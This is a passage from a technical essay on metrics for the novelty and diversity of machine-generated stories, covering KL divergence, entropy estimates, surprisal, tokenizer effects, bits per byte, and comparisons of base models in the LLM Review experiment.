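where n is the number of existing problems, m is the number of new ones and d is the number of dimensions. For each new problem i, νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the existing problems, and ρᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new ones. Garg and colleagues mostly use k = 4. Distant neighbours mean that a region is sparsely filled, so a large ratio means that the new set is denser there than the old one.

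Suppose there are 1,000 existing problems and 501 new ones in 10 dimensions. If every νᵢ is 0.4 and every ρᵢ is 0.2, the novelty is 10 log 2 + log 2, or about 7.6 nats.

The estimate can be negative, although a true KL divergence can't. This happened when Garg and colleagues compared part of a collection with the whole, because each problem had closer neighbours in the whole collection than in its own part. They accept negative estimates because they use the score only for relative comparisons.

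For diversity they use differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities such as embeddings:

h(Q) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

They estimate it from the same kind of distances:

diversity = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log V + (d/N) Σ log ρᵢ

Here N is the number of problems in the set, V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Only the last term depends on where the embeddings lie. In 10 dimensions, halving every distance lowers the diversity by 10 log 2, or 6.9 nats. Such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, so Garg and colleagues first compress the 768-dimensional embeddings from *all-mpnet-base-v2*, and they recommend reducing them to 8 to 12 dimensions.

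The two scores pull against each other, because KL divergence can be written as

KL(Q‖P) = −∫ q(x) log p(x) dx − h(Q)

The first term grows as the new problems move into regions where existing ones are rare. The second subtracts the new set's diversity, so a tight cluster of unusual problems has a higher novelty score than a wide range of equally unusual ones. In the example above, moving the new problems closer together until every ρᵢ is 0.1 would raise the novelty from 7.6 to 14.6 without making any problem less like the existing ones. If the new set were a hundred exact copies of one problem, every ρᵢ would be zero and the novelty would be infinite. Garg and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their sets, and anyone using this score for stories would need to do the same and report the diversity beside it.

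On existing collections, the novelty score mostly matched expectations. Problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, were novel relative to a set of basic Python exercises, while a set already known to resemble those exercises scored low. The generated sets were generally more novel and more diverse than the sets they started from. They lost some of that novelty when Garg and colleagues edited the problems and filtered them, including by discarding those the model couldn't solve. Garg and colleagues suggest the most novel problems were also the hardest for the model.

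### When distance from human writing is a merit

InfoSynth's novelty score is KL(Q‖P), the divergence that Pillutla and colleagues treat as an error. A collection of truly original stories would increase this divergence, which would raise its novelty score and lower its MAUVE score. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that MAUVE "rewards model text which resembles human-authored text".

How to interpret the comparison depends partly on what the texts are for. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses language models to imitate people who write to chatbots or post on Reddit, so any distance from real messages is a failure. Its pretrained-only models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE. For new exam problems, such a close match might mean that they only reword the old ones.

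If the purpose is original writing, the quality of the distant texts also matters. Programming problems are fairly easy to check because a program can run the solutions. Garg and colleagues also checked 100 problems from each set by hand and found 96% to 98% of them correct. Someone has to read the stories, and the most useful ones to read are in the clusters where generated stories most outnumber human ones, because those clusters contain either a new kind of story or a malfunction.

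The distance may also come from a difference in genre. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compares several methods of preventing repetition, and all their MAUVE scores are below 0.1. The prompts asked for creative writing, dialogue and the like, but the human texts came from Wikipedia, so the paper uses the scores only to rank the methods. A human baseline would reveal this kind of mismatch. If people answered the same prompts and their texts were just as far from Wikipedia, genre would explain the distance, and it would not count for or against the model.

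Finally, a collection can be far from human writing because it lacks kinds of text that people write. For example, if a model never writes comedy, its collection differs from human writing even if nothing in it is new.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are two scores intended to distinguish generated texts that are unlike human writing from human writing that the generated texts fail to cover. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall within the region of human writing, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the region of generated writing. In the version that Pillutla and colleagues tested, each human text has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest human neighbour. A generated text counts towards precision if it lies in at least one of these neighbourhoods. Recall uses the same rule with the two collections swapped.

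On web text from GPT-2, recall rose with model size, as expected, but precision fell, so by this measure the smallest model's text was the most human-like. With nucleus sampling, however, readers in the 2021 study rated the smallest model's text as the least human-like and the largest model's as the most. Precision also rose with text length, although long texts from these models tend to drift off topic. The sampling results were also the reverse of what Pillutla and colleagues expected, with precision highest when the model could use every token and recall highest when it left out the least probable 10%. The same trends appeared at all neighbourhood sizes from k = 1 to k = 25.

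One possible cause is that an isolated human text has a very large neighbourhood, because its nearest human neighbours are far away. A poor machine-generated text can then count as human just because it falls within that neighbourhood.

This is a reason for caution about findings that rest on such scores. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) reports that instruction tuning with human feedback raises precision and lowers recall, and interprets this as better quality with less diversity. The loss of diversity fits other evidence, such as West and Potts's comparison of random numbers. The precision result would be more convincing alongside readers' ratings.

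### Do models match the diversity of their training data?

A high MAUVE score doesn't rule out a loss of diversity, because MAUVE doesn't measure variety within a cluster. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) measured diversity directly for OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three pretrained-only models with roughly a billion parameters each and public training text. They took up to 30,000 short openings from the training text, usually three tokens long, and had each model continue them for two tokens. They compared these continuations with the ones in the training text.

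Two sets of continuations could differ in diversity just because their openings do, so both sets use the same openings and the measure subtracts the openings' own diversity:

H(Y|X) = H(K_XY/n) − H(K_X/n)

K_X is a matrix of similarities between the n openings. Each entry of K_XY is the similarity between two openings multiplied by the similarity between their continuations. H is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, as in the Vendi Score, so the exponential of H(Y|X) is the Vendi Score of the opening-and-continuation pairs divided by the Vendi Score of the openings. Suppose two continuations are sampled for each of two unrelated openings. If all four continuations are unrelated, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each opening gets the same continuation both times, the ratio is 2/2 = 1.

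With 20,000 pairs, the results were as follows.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from all tokens | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, nucleus sampling | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, most probable token only | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

The bottom row is unsurprising, since a model that always picks the most probable token can continue a given opening in only one way. Sampling from all tokens is the fairest test because it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. With this method, diversity was still 12% lower than in the training text for OLMo and 8% lower for the other two. It was also lower for larger models, by 12% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 10% for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Some loss of diversity therefore occurs before instruction tuning.

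The values depend on the encoder and similarity function, so they are not literal counts of possible continuations. OLMo's training text scores 339 with the default settings, 50 with a different encoder and 2.7 when cosine similarity replaces the default similarity function. The order of the four rows stayed the same in these checks. Wu and Farnia also counted country names in OLMo's continuations and in the training text, and converted the frequencies into an effective number of equally common countries. The results followed the same order, with 54 for the training text, 42 for sampling from all tokens and 27 for choosing the most probable token. With the most probable token, the UK and the United States each made up about 20% of all mentions, compared with 8% and 4% in the training text.

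A two-token continuation is much shorter than a story, but Wu and Farnia also tested continuations of up to 64 tokens. The shortfall was larger for longer continuations and for shorter openings. An 8-token opening constrains what follows much less than a 32-token one, and a creative-writing prompt usually constrains it even less. The shortfall might therefore be larger for stories, but Wu and Farnia didn't test any.

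Raising the temperature can restore the missing entropy. At about 1.9, OLMo's continuations were roughly as diverse as the training text, but 7% of them fell outside the estimated region of the training continuations. Wu and Farnia instead generate ten continuations per opening and give more weight to the underrepresented ones, which left only 2% outside that region. They also count their continuations' lower average surprisal as an advantage (3.71, compared with 4.94 at the high temperature). This is less convincing, because the training text averaged 4.68, which is closer to the high-temperature result.

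### Why small samples understate diversity

Entropy-based diversity scores are too low when the sample is small, because a sample of 100 stories can include at most 100 kinds of story, however many kinds there are. The word entropy of a short text is too low for the same reason.

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) explain in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* why samples understate diversity on average. Averaged over all possible samples, each kind of text appears at its true frequency, so the true distribution is a blend of the sample distributions. Entropy is concave, which means that a blend has at least the average entropy of its parts. The true entropy is therefore at least as high as the average sample's. For r kinds of text and a large sample of n texts, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. With 1,000 kinds and 10,000 texts, that is 0.05 nats, which lowers the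 effective number of kinds by about 5%. Farnia and colleagues also prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the sample grows, and Wu and Farnia extend the proof to their own measure.

Equal sample sizes are necessary but don't remove the problem, because the more diverse source's entropy is underestimated by more. Suppose one author writes two kinds of story equally often and another writes eight. Their true entropies are 1 bit and 3 bits. In samples of two stories from each, the average entropies are 0.5 and 0.875 bits, so the average measured difference is 0.375 bits instead of 2.

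The larger OLMo model shows the same effect on real text. With 2,500 pairs, the training text scored 86.9 and the model, sampling from all tokens, scored 81.8, which is 6% lower. With 20,000 pairs, the scores were 339.2 and 298.4, a 12% shortfall. Both scores were still rising, so the final difference could be larger.

InfoSynth's entropy estimate has the opposite bias. Garg and colleagues found that it makes large sets look less diverse than they are, because neighbours are closer together in a larger set. They therefore draw samples of the same size from each set, either 150 or 800 problems depending on the comparison, and average the results over 250 draws. The same precaution suits the Vendi Score. Repeating the comparison at several sample sizes would also show whether the gap between human and generated stories is still widening as the samples grow.

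## What is surprisal, and why does it depend on the model?

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under a language model's probabilities. Computing it takes neither a reference corpus nor a sample of other texts, because what the model learned in training takes their place. For the j-th token of a text,

surprisal of xⱼ = −log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Among the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" in Jurafsky and Martin's example, *all* has the lowest surprisal (1.18 bits) and *that* has the highest (3.64 bits). A token certain to come next has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

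The token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so the surprisals add up to the text's total surprisal. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, interpret this total as the number of bits needed to store the text with a compression scheme built from the model. Dividing by the number of tokens, L, gives the average:

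average surprisal = −(1/L) Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average in nats, or 2 raised to the power of the average in bits. A perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*). If Li and colleagues report their averages in nats, the single agent's 0.476 is a perplexity of about 1.6 and LLM Review's 0.573 is about 1.8.

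The average perplexity of a set of texts depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking the exponential. Two equally long stories with average surprisals of 1 and 3 nats have perplexities of 2.7 and 20.1, which average 11.4. Averaging the surprisals first and then taking the exponential gives 7.4. A paper that reports an "average perplexity" should state which method it used.

An average also doesn't show where the improbable tokens are. Forty tokens at 1.5 bits each have the same average surprisal as 39 tokens at 1 bit and one at 21 bits. In a detective story, the 21-bit token could be the word that reveals the murderer or a typing error.

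Researchers disagree about whether high surprisal is good. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses low perplexity as a rough sign of text quality, while Lu, Liu and colleagues test high perplexity as a possible sign of creativity. Shuffling a story's words would sharply raise its surprisal but leave its KL divergence unchanged.

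### When the writer scores its own text

Li and colleagues take the probabilities from the same model that wrote the story. Suppose a model writes each possible text x with probability p(x). The average surprisal of its texts, weighted by how often it writes them, is

Σ p(x) × [−log p(x)] = H(p)

The expected surprisal of a model's own output, scored by that same model, is the entropy of the model's distribution. Own-model surprisal therefore estimates how widely the model's choices spread, regardless of what those choices are. A model that is certain to write one particular sentence scores 0 bits, even if nobody has ever written anything like it, while a model that is equally likely to write either of two clichés scores 1 bit.

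So Li and colleagues are right to classify surprisal as a measure of diversity. A high score means that the model could easily have written something else in the same situation. But the score doesn't measure differences between situations. If three agents had different personas, and each persona led with certainty to a different story, every story would have a surprisal of 0 even though all three were different.

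The spread is also measured over wordings, so it can be enormous even when the ideas vary little. A 300-word story has roughly 400 tokens. At 0.476 nats per token, its total surprisal is about 190 nats, or 275 bits, so the chance of getting exactly the same story again from the same prompt is about 1 in 2²⁷⁵. The model could still tell the same plot every time. For example, "Time is a river" and "Time is like a river" are different texts, so a model that sometimes writes one and sometimes the other has higher surprisal, even though both use the same metaphor.

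Scoring a text with the model that wrote it also requires access to that model's probabilities. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) reports that many companies that offer models over the internet withhold or restrict these probabilities. Human-written text can't be scored this way because a human author has no such probabilities to obtain.

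### When one model scores everyone's text

The alternative is to choose one scoring model and run every text through it, whoever wrote it. Let p be the writer's distribution, as before, and let q be the scoring model's. The average surprisal is now the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x). As with word frequencies, this is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence:

cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part is the writer's entropy, which own-model scoring estimates. The second is the KL divergence of the writer from the scoring model, over whole texts instead of single words. Unlike the first, it resembles novelty, with the scoring model's predictions in place of a reference corpus. A fixed-model score adds the two together, so writers can reach the same score with quite different amounts of each.

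| Writer | Probability of each sentence under the scoring model | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Fixed-model surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice between two clichés | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always the same unheard-of sentence | 1/2⁴⁰ | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fair choice among 2²⁰ unheard-of sentences | 1/2⁴⁰ | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The second writer repeats itself forever and the third chooses from about a million sentences, but their surprisals are equal because each of the third writer's sentences is just as improbable as the second's. The third writer's KL divergence is lower than the second's because its distribution is spread out, like the scoring model's.

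Scoring each machine-written text under both its own model and a fixed model can separate the entropy from the KL divergence. Subtracting the total own-model surprisal from the total fixed-model surprisal, and averaging over many texts, gives an estimate of the KL divergence. This can't be done for human authors, because their entropy is unknown. So if human stories have a higher fixed-model surprisal than a chatbot's, people may write less conventionally, or they may just differ more from each other.

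The KL part also includes the scoring model's mistakes, so even ordinary human writing has a positive divergence from an imperfect model of human writing. Mielke and colleagues faced this problem when they compared how hard 69 languages are to predict. They trained a model for each language on translations of the same material, such as the Bible, so the test sentences had nearly the same content across languages. When one translation still had higher surprisal, either the translator had added information or the model had failed to anticipate predictable words. They suspected that the models were responsible for much of the difference.

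### Training data, size and instruction tuning

A scoring model gives low surprisal to text that resembles its training data. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes that perplexity may approach 1, the lowest possible value, if the text was in the training data and the model is powerful enough to memorise it. The opening of a famous novel could therefore have lower surprisal than a routine story written yesterday. This makes well-known fiction a poor human baseline. Unpublished stories, or those published after the scoring model's training cutoff, are safer.

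A text's perplexity depends on its style as well as its subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues scored summaries of the same films from three websites and found an average perplexity of 10.1 for Wikipedia, 10.9 for The Movie Spoiler and 9.6 for MoviePooper. In their main comparison, machine-written plots averaged 7.4 and human-written plots 7.0. Average perplexity thus differed more between websites than between human and machine writing, and both differences were small compared with the variation within each group.

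A weak scoring model assigns high surprisal to text that a better model would predict easily. For instance, it may fail to track which characters are in the room, and so assign high surprisal to a character's name in every scene. These errors are unlikely to add the same amount to every token of every text, which would leave the ranking of the texts unchanged. A story with a long, carefully prepared ending is harder for a weak model to predict than a string of stock scenes, so the model will probably overstate the story's surprisal by more.

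Instruction tuning moves probability towards the answers a chatbot is supposed to give. The preference for 7 in West and Potts's random-number test is an example. Suppose a tuned model, choosing from 0 to 10, gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and each of the other ten numbers 0.02. The answer 7 then has a surprisal of 0.3 bits, and the answer 3 has 5.6 bits. If all the numbers were equally likely, each would have 3.5 bits. Surprisal under a tuned model partly measures distance from a chatbot's habits, so a pretrained-only model is probably better for measuring how far a text departs from human writing. Tutone and colleagues use one, Llama-3-8B, as the scoring model in their main comparison.

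### The text that comes before

Surprisal depends on all the text that precedes the token in the model's context, including instructions and other material that never appears in the finished story. Suppose a story describes a spaceship with a hull made of glass. After the original prompt, the scoring model might give *glass* a probability of 0.01, a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If the context includes a reviewer's comment suggesting a glass ship, the same model might give *glass* a probability of 0.5 in the same sentence, a surprisal of 1 bit.

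This affects the *LLM Review* experiment because a revising agent's context includes its first draft and its peers' comments, while the single agent's contains only its instructions. Li and colleagues say they took the probabilities from the model's outputs. If they recorded them while the model was writing, the rise from 0.476 to 0.573 reflects both a change in the stories and a change in the text that preceded them. The extra text could lower the score, since sentences copied from the draft would have a surprisal close to zero, or raise it, since a comment asking for something more original might make the next words less predictable. Rescoring every finished story with only the original prompt before it would remove the difference in context.

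Even without a prompt, a model predicts each token after the first using the earlier tokens as context. Biderman and colleagues describe an "early token curse", in which the first tokens of a text are hard to predict because little comes before them. Suppose the first 50 tokens have a surprisal of 6 bits each and all later tokens have 3. A text of 100 tokens then averages 4.5 bits per token, and a text of 400 tokens averages 3.4. Short texts therefore score higher, much as they do on KL divergence, so texts being compared should be of similar length.

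The problem recurs in long texts, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once and a program normally cuts longer texts into pieces. With a limit of 2,048, a text of 4,500 tokens becomes three pieces, and the model processes each one without the text that came before it. Overlapping the pieces gives more tokens a proper context but requires more computation.

### Before or after temperature and top-p

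Programs usually adjust a model's probabilities before drawing tokens from them. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues use a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours the more probable tokens. They also use nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A program can read the probabilities before or after these adjustments, and Li and colleagues don't specify which they did.

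For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", applying the temperature first and top-p second has this effect.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Surprisal before (bits) | Surprisal after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| *the* | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| *your* | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| *that* | 0.08 | 0 | 3.64 | infinite |

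A program that writes with the adjusted probabilities never produces *that*. Over many of its continuations, the average surprisal is 1.44 bits when measured with the adjusted probabilities and 1.56 bits when measured with the original ones, a difference of about 8% for the same text.

The adjusted probabilities give the entropy of the system's output, while the original ones give its cross-entropy under the unadjusted model. The difference is clearest when a program always picks the most probable token. Every token it writes then has an adjusted probability of 1, so every text has a surprisal of 0. Under the original probabilities, the same texts have positive surprisals that vary from text to text.

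All five methods in the *LLM Review* experiment used the same settings, so the uncertainty matters less for comparing them than for interpreting a value such as 0.476. Adjusted probabilities are unsuitable for scoring another writer's text, because a single token outside the permitted set would make the total surprisal infinite.

### Tokens, words and bytes

Models also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 200-letter passage, so that its total surprisal is 120 bits under both. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 40 tokens, the average is 3.0 bits per token and the perplexity is 8.0. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 50, the average is 2.4 bits per token and the perplexity is 5.3. The passage seems much less surprising under the second model, although both models assign it the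 same probability.

Unfamiliar words make the gap wider. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *covid*, which a tokenizer built before the pandemic would split into several tokens. The same happens to invented names in science fiction. Once the first piece of a name has appeared, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, particularly when the name has occurred before. These pieces add little to the total surprisal but increase the number of tokens, so they can lower the average per token.

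One remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide the total by the number of words. Bits per byte, which is more common, divides by the number of bytes the text takes up in a computer file:

bits per byte = total surprisal in bits / bytes = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the passage above has 200 bytes. The first model gives 0.20 × 3.0 = 0.6 bits per byte and the second gives 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, so the two scores now match. Biderman and colleagues call this measure "tokenization-agnostic" and compute it in their widely used evaluation software.

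Even with a single scoring model, the choice of denominator can change which text scores higher, because texts differ in how many bytes their tokens cover. Suppose two stories each have a total surprisal of 1,200 bits. The first has 400 tokens and 2,000 bytes, and the second, which is full of invented names, has 480 tokens and 1,600 bytes. The first story scores higher per token, at 3.0 bits against 2.5, but lower per byte, at 0.60 against 0.75. Typography also has a small effect. In UTF-8, a curly quotation mark or a long dash takes three bytes, while a straight quotation mark or a hyphen takes one, so it helps to standardise punctuation before counting.

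The total surprisal is slightly too high whichever denominator a researcher chooses. Most texts can be split into tokens in more than one way, and programs normally count the probability of only one of those ways.

### Why bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer

In November 2026, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, showed that bits per byte does not treat all tokenizers alike. Their test uses models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the measure were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would tie. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token costs log₂ V bits, so

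bits per byte of an untrained model = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

Vocabulary size affects a model's score even when the model has learned nothing about language and gives every token equal probability. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which reduces the number of tokens per byte, and more of them, which increases the number of bits per token. The two changes don't cancel. A model with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, scores 1 × 8 = 8 bits per byte, while a model with 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each scores ¼ × 16 = 4 bits per byte.

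Untrained models scored lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi, and 117,000 on Russian. The method of building the vocabulary also matters. Two published tokenizers, each with about 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

An untrained model can score below 8 bits per byte because most tokenizers' vocabularies are built from a large body of text, with common sequences such as *the* or *ing* given a token of their own. Choosing tokens at random from such a vocabulary produces common sequences far more often than choosing bytes at random does. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of fixed length and has a token for every possible block, the untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

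Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no measure can repair this without giving up something else. They list three properties that a measure for comparing models ought to have:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of the data gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
- Untrained models get the same score with every tokenizer.

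No measure has all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions. Suppose the data come from the first untrained model's distribution. A model with the first tokenizer can make the same predictions as the second untrained model. The first untrained model scores better than this copy by the first property, and the copy scores the same as the second untrained model by the second property. The first untrained model therefore scores better than the second, which contradicts the third property.

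Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Average surprisal per token lacks both the second and the third. Subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's gives a measure with the third property but not the second, so two models that assign the same probability to every text could get different scores.

### What the result means for scoring texts

Schaeffer and Koyejo compare the quality of models on a fixed text, where a lower score is supposed to mean a better model. They found, for example, that bits per byte was only weakly related to test results among 85 versions of one network with different tokenizers. This is a problem for ranking models, but it doesn't directly affect ranking stories, where the scoring model is fixed and the text varies.

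The second property matters most for scoring texts. If two scoring models assign the same probability to every story, they should give every story the same score, and with bits per byte they do. Untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores, but this doesn't matter when one model scores all the texts, since there is only one tokenizer. It isn't really a fault in own-model scoring either, because the aim there is to measure how widely the writer's texts spread, and the tokenizer helps determine which texts the writer produces.

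An untrained scoring model with a vocabulary of V tokens would give each text a total surprisal of log₂ V times its number of tokens. A story with many invented names would therefore score higher than an equally long story in everyday words, because invented names usually split into more tokens. Part of any scoring model's score probably comes from the text used to build its vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

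Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that any measure with the first property for exact texts must depend on how the model divides its probability between answers that mean the same thing but use different words. For stories, this means that surprisal will always count choices between phrases such as "the engine died" and "the engine failed" along with choices about the plot, whatever the denominator.

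### Does a fixed scoring model solve the problem?

A fixed scoring model removes several of these differences, because it scores every text with the same training data, tokenizer and, if the researcher is careful, context. The method also works for human authors and for commercial models whose probabilities are private, because it requires only the finished text. Tutone and colleagues could therefore score 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum on the same scale as 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scoring each text with the model that wrote it doesn't allow this comparison, which is why Li and colleagues leave surprisal out when they compare different base models.

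The common scale still reflects what one model has learned, and that model may give lower surprisal to text like its own. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* used the same model to write and to score. Human text generally had higher perplexity than text the model had written mostly by itself, and human text that the model had modified fell in between. The paper attributes this pattern partly to authorship, since human text may differ from how the model tends to write, and it recommends interpreting the values relative to each model's baseline.

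The effect may extend to text by other models. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) scored English answers by people and by ChatGPT with GPT-2 small, and Chinese answers with a comparable model. ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity in both languages, and many more of the human answers had very high perplexity. But among the film plots of Lu, Liu and colleagues, the machine-written ones had slightly higher perplexity. The two comparisons used different texts and different writing models, so they don't show that changing the scoring model reversed the result.

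The bias favors models related to the scoring model when researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of quality, and penalizes them when researchers treat high surprisal as a sign of novelty. For example, if a Llama model scores stories by another Llama model and by one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen stories might seem more novel just because the scoring model is worse at predicting Qwen's typical patterns.

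The best way to test whether rankings depend on the scoring model would be to score the same stories with several models and compare the rankings. None of the studies above reports doing this. Tutone and colleagues came closest. They calculated perplexity with two models, the pretrained-only Llama-3-8B and the much larger, instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. They compared the first set of scores with human ratings and the second with the larger model's own ratings, but they didn't compare the two sets with each other. There are therefore strong theoretical reasons to think rankings depend on the scoring model, but the idea has hardly been tested in this literature.

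The missing test would be easy to run, because Tutone and colleagues have published their stories and code. It should use scoring models from several families, since two Llama models may well make the same errors. It should also give each model the same context and report both bits per byte and perplexity. If the scoring models all produced nearly the same rankings, the choice among them would matter little for stories of this kind. If they disagreed mainly about stories generated by models from their own families, researchers could avoid the worst of the bias by choosing a scoring model from a family that generated none of the stories.

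## Can the corpus-based scores be compared across base models?

Researchers can compare KL divergence, nearest-neighbour distance and embedding volume gain across base models as measurements of finished stories. But a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model writes more novel stories, because models also differ in story length, formatting and how often they write nonsense, all of which affect the scores.

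### What a shared corpus and encoder achieve

Li and colleagues leave surprisal out of their comparison of base models because it is computed from each model's own probabilities. They keep the other three scores, which use the same novels and encoder for every model.

This reasoning is right about the measuring procedure. If a Llama model and a Qwen model both wrote "The airlock hissed open", own-model surprisal would give the sentence a different value for each model. The corpus-based scores depend only on the text, so they would be the same for both models.

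It doesn't follow that equal scores for different texts mean equal novelty. Roughly, the gap between two models' average scores has two parts:

gap in score = gap in novelty + effect of everything else that differs between the texts

Li and colleagues compare five writing methods with a single Llama model, so much of the base model's effect on the scores probably cancels. The model's training data and its response to the temperature setting stay the same, although the length of its stories may not. Changing the base model can change all three at once.

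### Results for five base models

Li and colleagues ran LLM Review with five instruction-tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two Llama 3.2 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The names in the table give the parameter counts in billions. The last column shows the average of the five grades GPT-4o gave the stories.

| Model | KL divergence | 1 − cosine similarity | Volume gain | Average grade (0–5) |
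|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.570 | 0.388 | 0.0068 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3B | 2.638 | 0.441 | 0.0211 | 4.00 |
| Llama 1B | 2.627 | 0.449 | 0.0213 | 3.73 |
| Qwen 3B | 2.254 | 0.386 | 0.0206 | 3.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.412 | 0.329 | 0.0196 | 3.37 |

All three novelty scores put six of the ten pairs of models in the same order. Each Llama model scores above GPT-4o and both Qwen models on every measure. The order of the other four pairs depends on the score used, although all three scores gave the same order for all ten pairs of writing methods.

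Which of the two Qwen models counts as more novel depends on the score. Qwen 1.5B has the higher KL divergence, by 0.158, while Qwen 3B is further from its nearest match in the novels, by 0.057. Both gaps are more than ten times the published spreads. These results are compatible, because the smaller model's words may be less typical of the novels while its scenes lie closer to one passage in them.

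GPT-4o is third on KL divergence and on nearest-neighbour distance, where it leads Qwen 3B by only 0.002. It is last on volume gain, with about a third of the gain of any other model.

The two Llama models are practically tied. Llama 1B is slightly ahead of Llama 3B on nearest-neighbour distance and volume gain, but by no more than the published spreads. Its stories received lower grades on all five aspects. These grades call for some caution because Tutone and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge gave machine-written stories perfect or nearly perfect marks on most aspects, while human readers did not. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o was grading its own stories here.

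Li and colleagues conclude from these results that novelty stays "relatively stable" across model sizes while the grades rise. This describes the Llama models well but not the Qwen models, whose novelty scores differ considerably. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that combines n-gram novelty and quality in a harmonic mean, also reports mixed results for OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. In simple children's stories, the share of new five-word sequences hardly changed (0.376 and 0.374), while quality rose from 0.614 to 0.766. In single lines of poetry, the share of new sequences rose from 0.324 to 0.413, while quality stayed about the same.

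The other conclusion is that GPT-4o may favour its own writing, because its stories earned the highest grades but had lower novelty scores. That is possible, but well-made conventional stories would show the same pattern even if the judge were impartial. The conclusion also depends on reading GPT-4o's low novelty scores as a sign that its stories are less original, which requires the scores to be comparable across models.

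### Gains within each model

Li and colleagues also report single-agent scores for two of the five models, which show what each wrote before any feedback.

| Score | Llama 3B: single agent | Llama 3B: LLM Review | Gain | Qwen 3B: single agent | Qwen 3B: LLM Review | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.233 | 2.638 | 0.405 | 2.205 | 2.254 | 0.049 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.345 | 0.441 | 0.096 | 0.346 | 0.386 | 0.040 |
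| Volume gain | 0.0138 | 0.0211 | 0.0073 | 0.0148 | 0.0206 | 0.0058 |

The two models nearly tied on KL divergence and nearest-neighbour distance when working alone, and Qwen 3B was slightly ahead on volume gain. With LLM Review, the gap between them on KL divergence is 0.384, up from 0.028. The five-model table therefore compares writing systems rather than base models. A high score can mean that a model writes unusual stories to begin with or that it changes its stories a lot when other agents criticise them. GPT-4o and the two smallest models have no single-agent scores that would separate these possibilities.

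How much Qwen 3B improves relative to Llama 3B also depends on the score. Its gain is 12% of Llama 3B's on KL divergence, 42% on nearest-neighbour distance and 79% on volume gain. It would be misleading to conclude from the KL result alone that LLM Review helps Llama eight times as much.

Qwen 3B's stories may have grown longer during revision. Extra length lowers KL divergence and usually raises volume gain. If Llama 3B's stories stayed the same length, Qwen 3B's would have to grow by at least 43% for length alone to explain the difference between the two models' KL gains. This assumes that KL divergence is measured in nats and that each story is scored separately, without smoothing. Alternatively, Qwen 3B may have added unfamiliar events but described them in ordinary words. The published averages fit either explanation, and average word counts would help distinguish them.

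### Story length and the number of chunks

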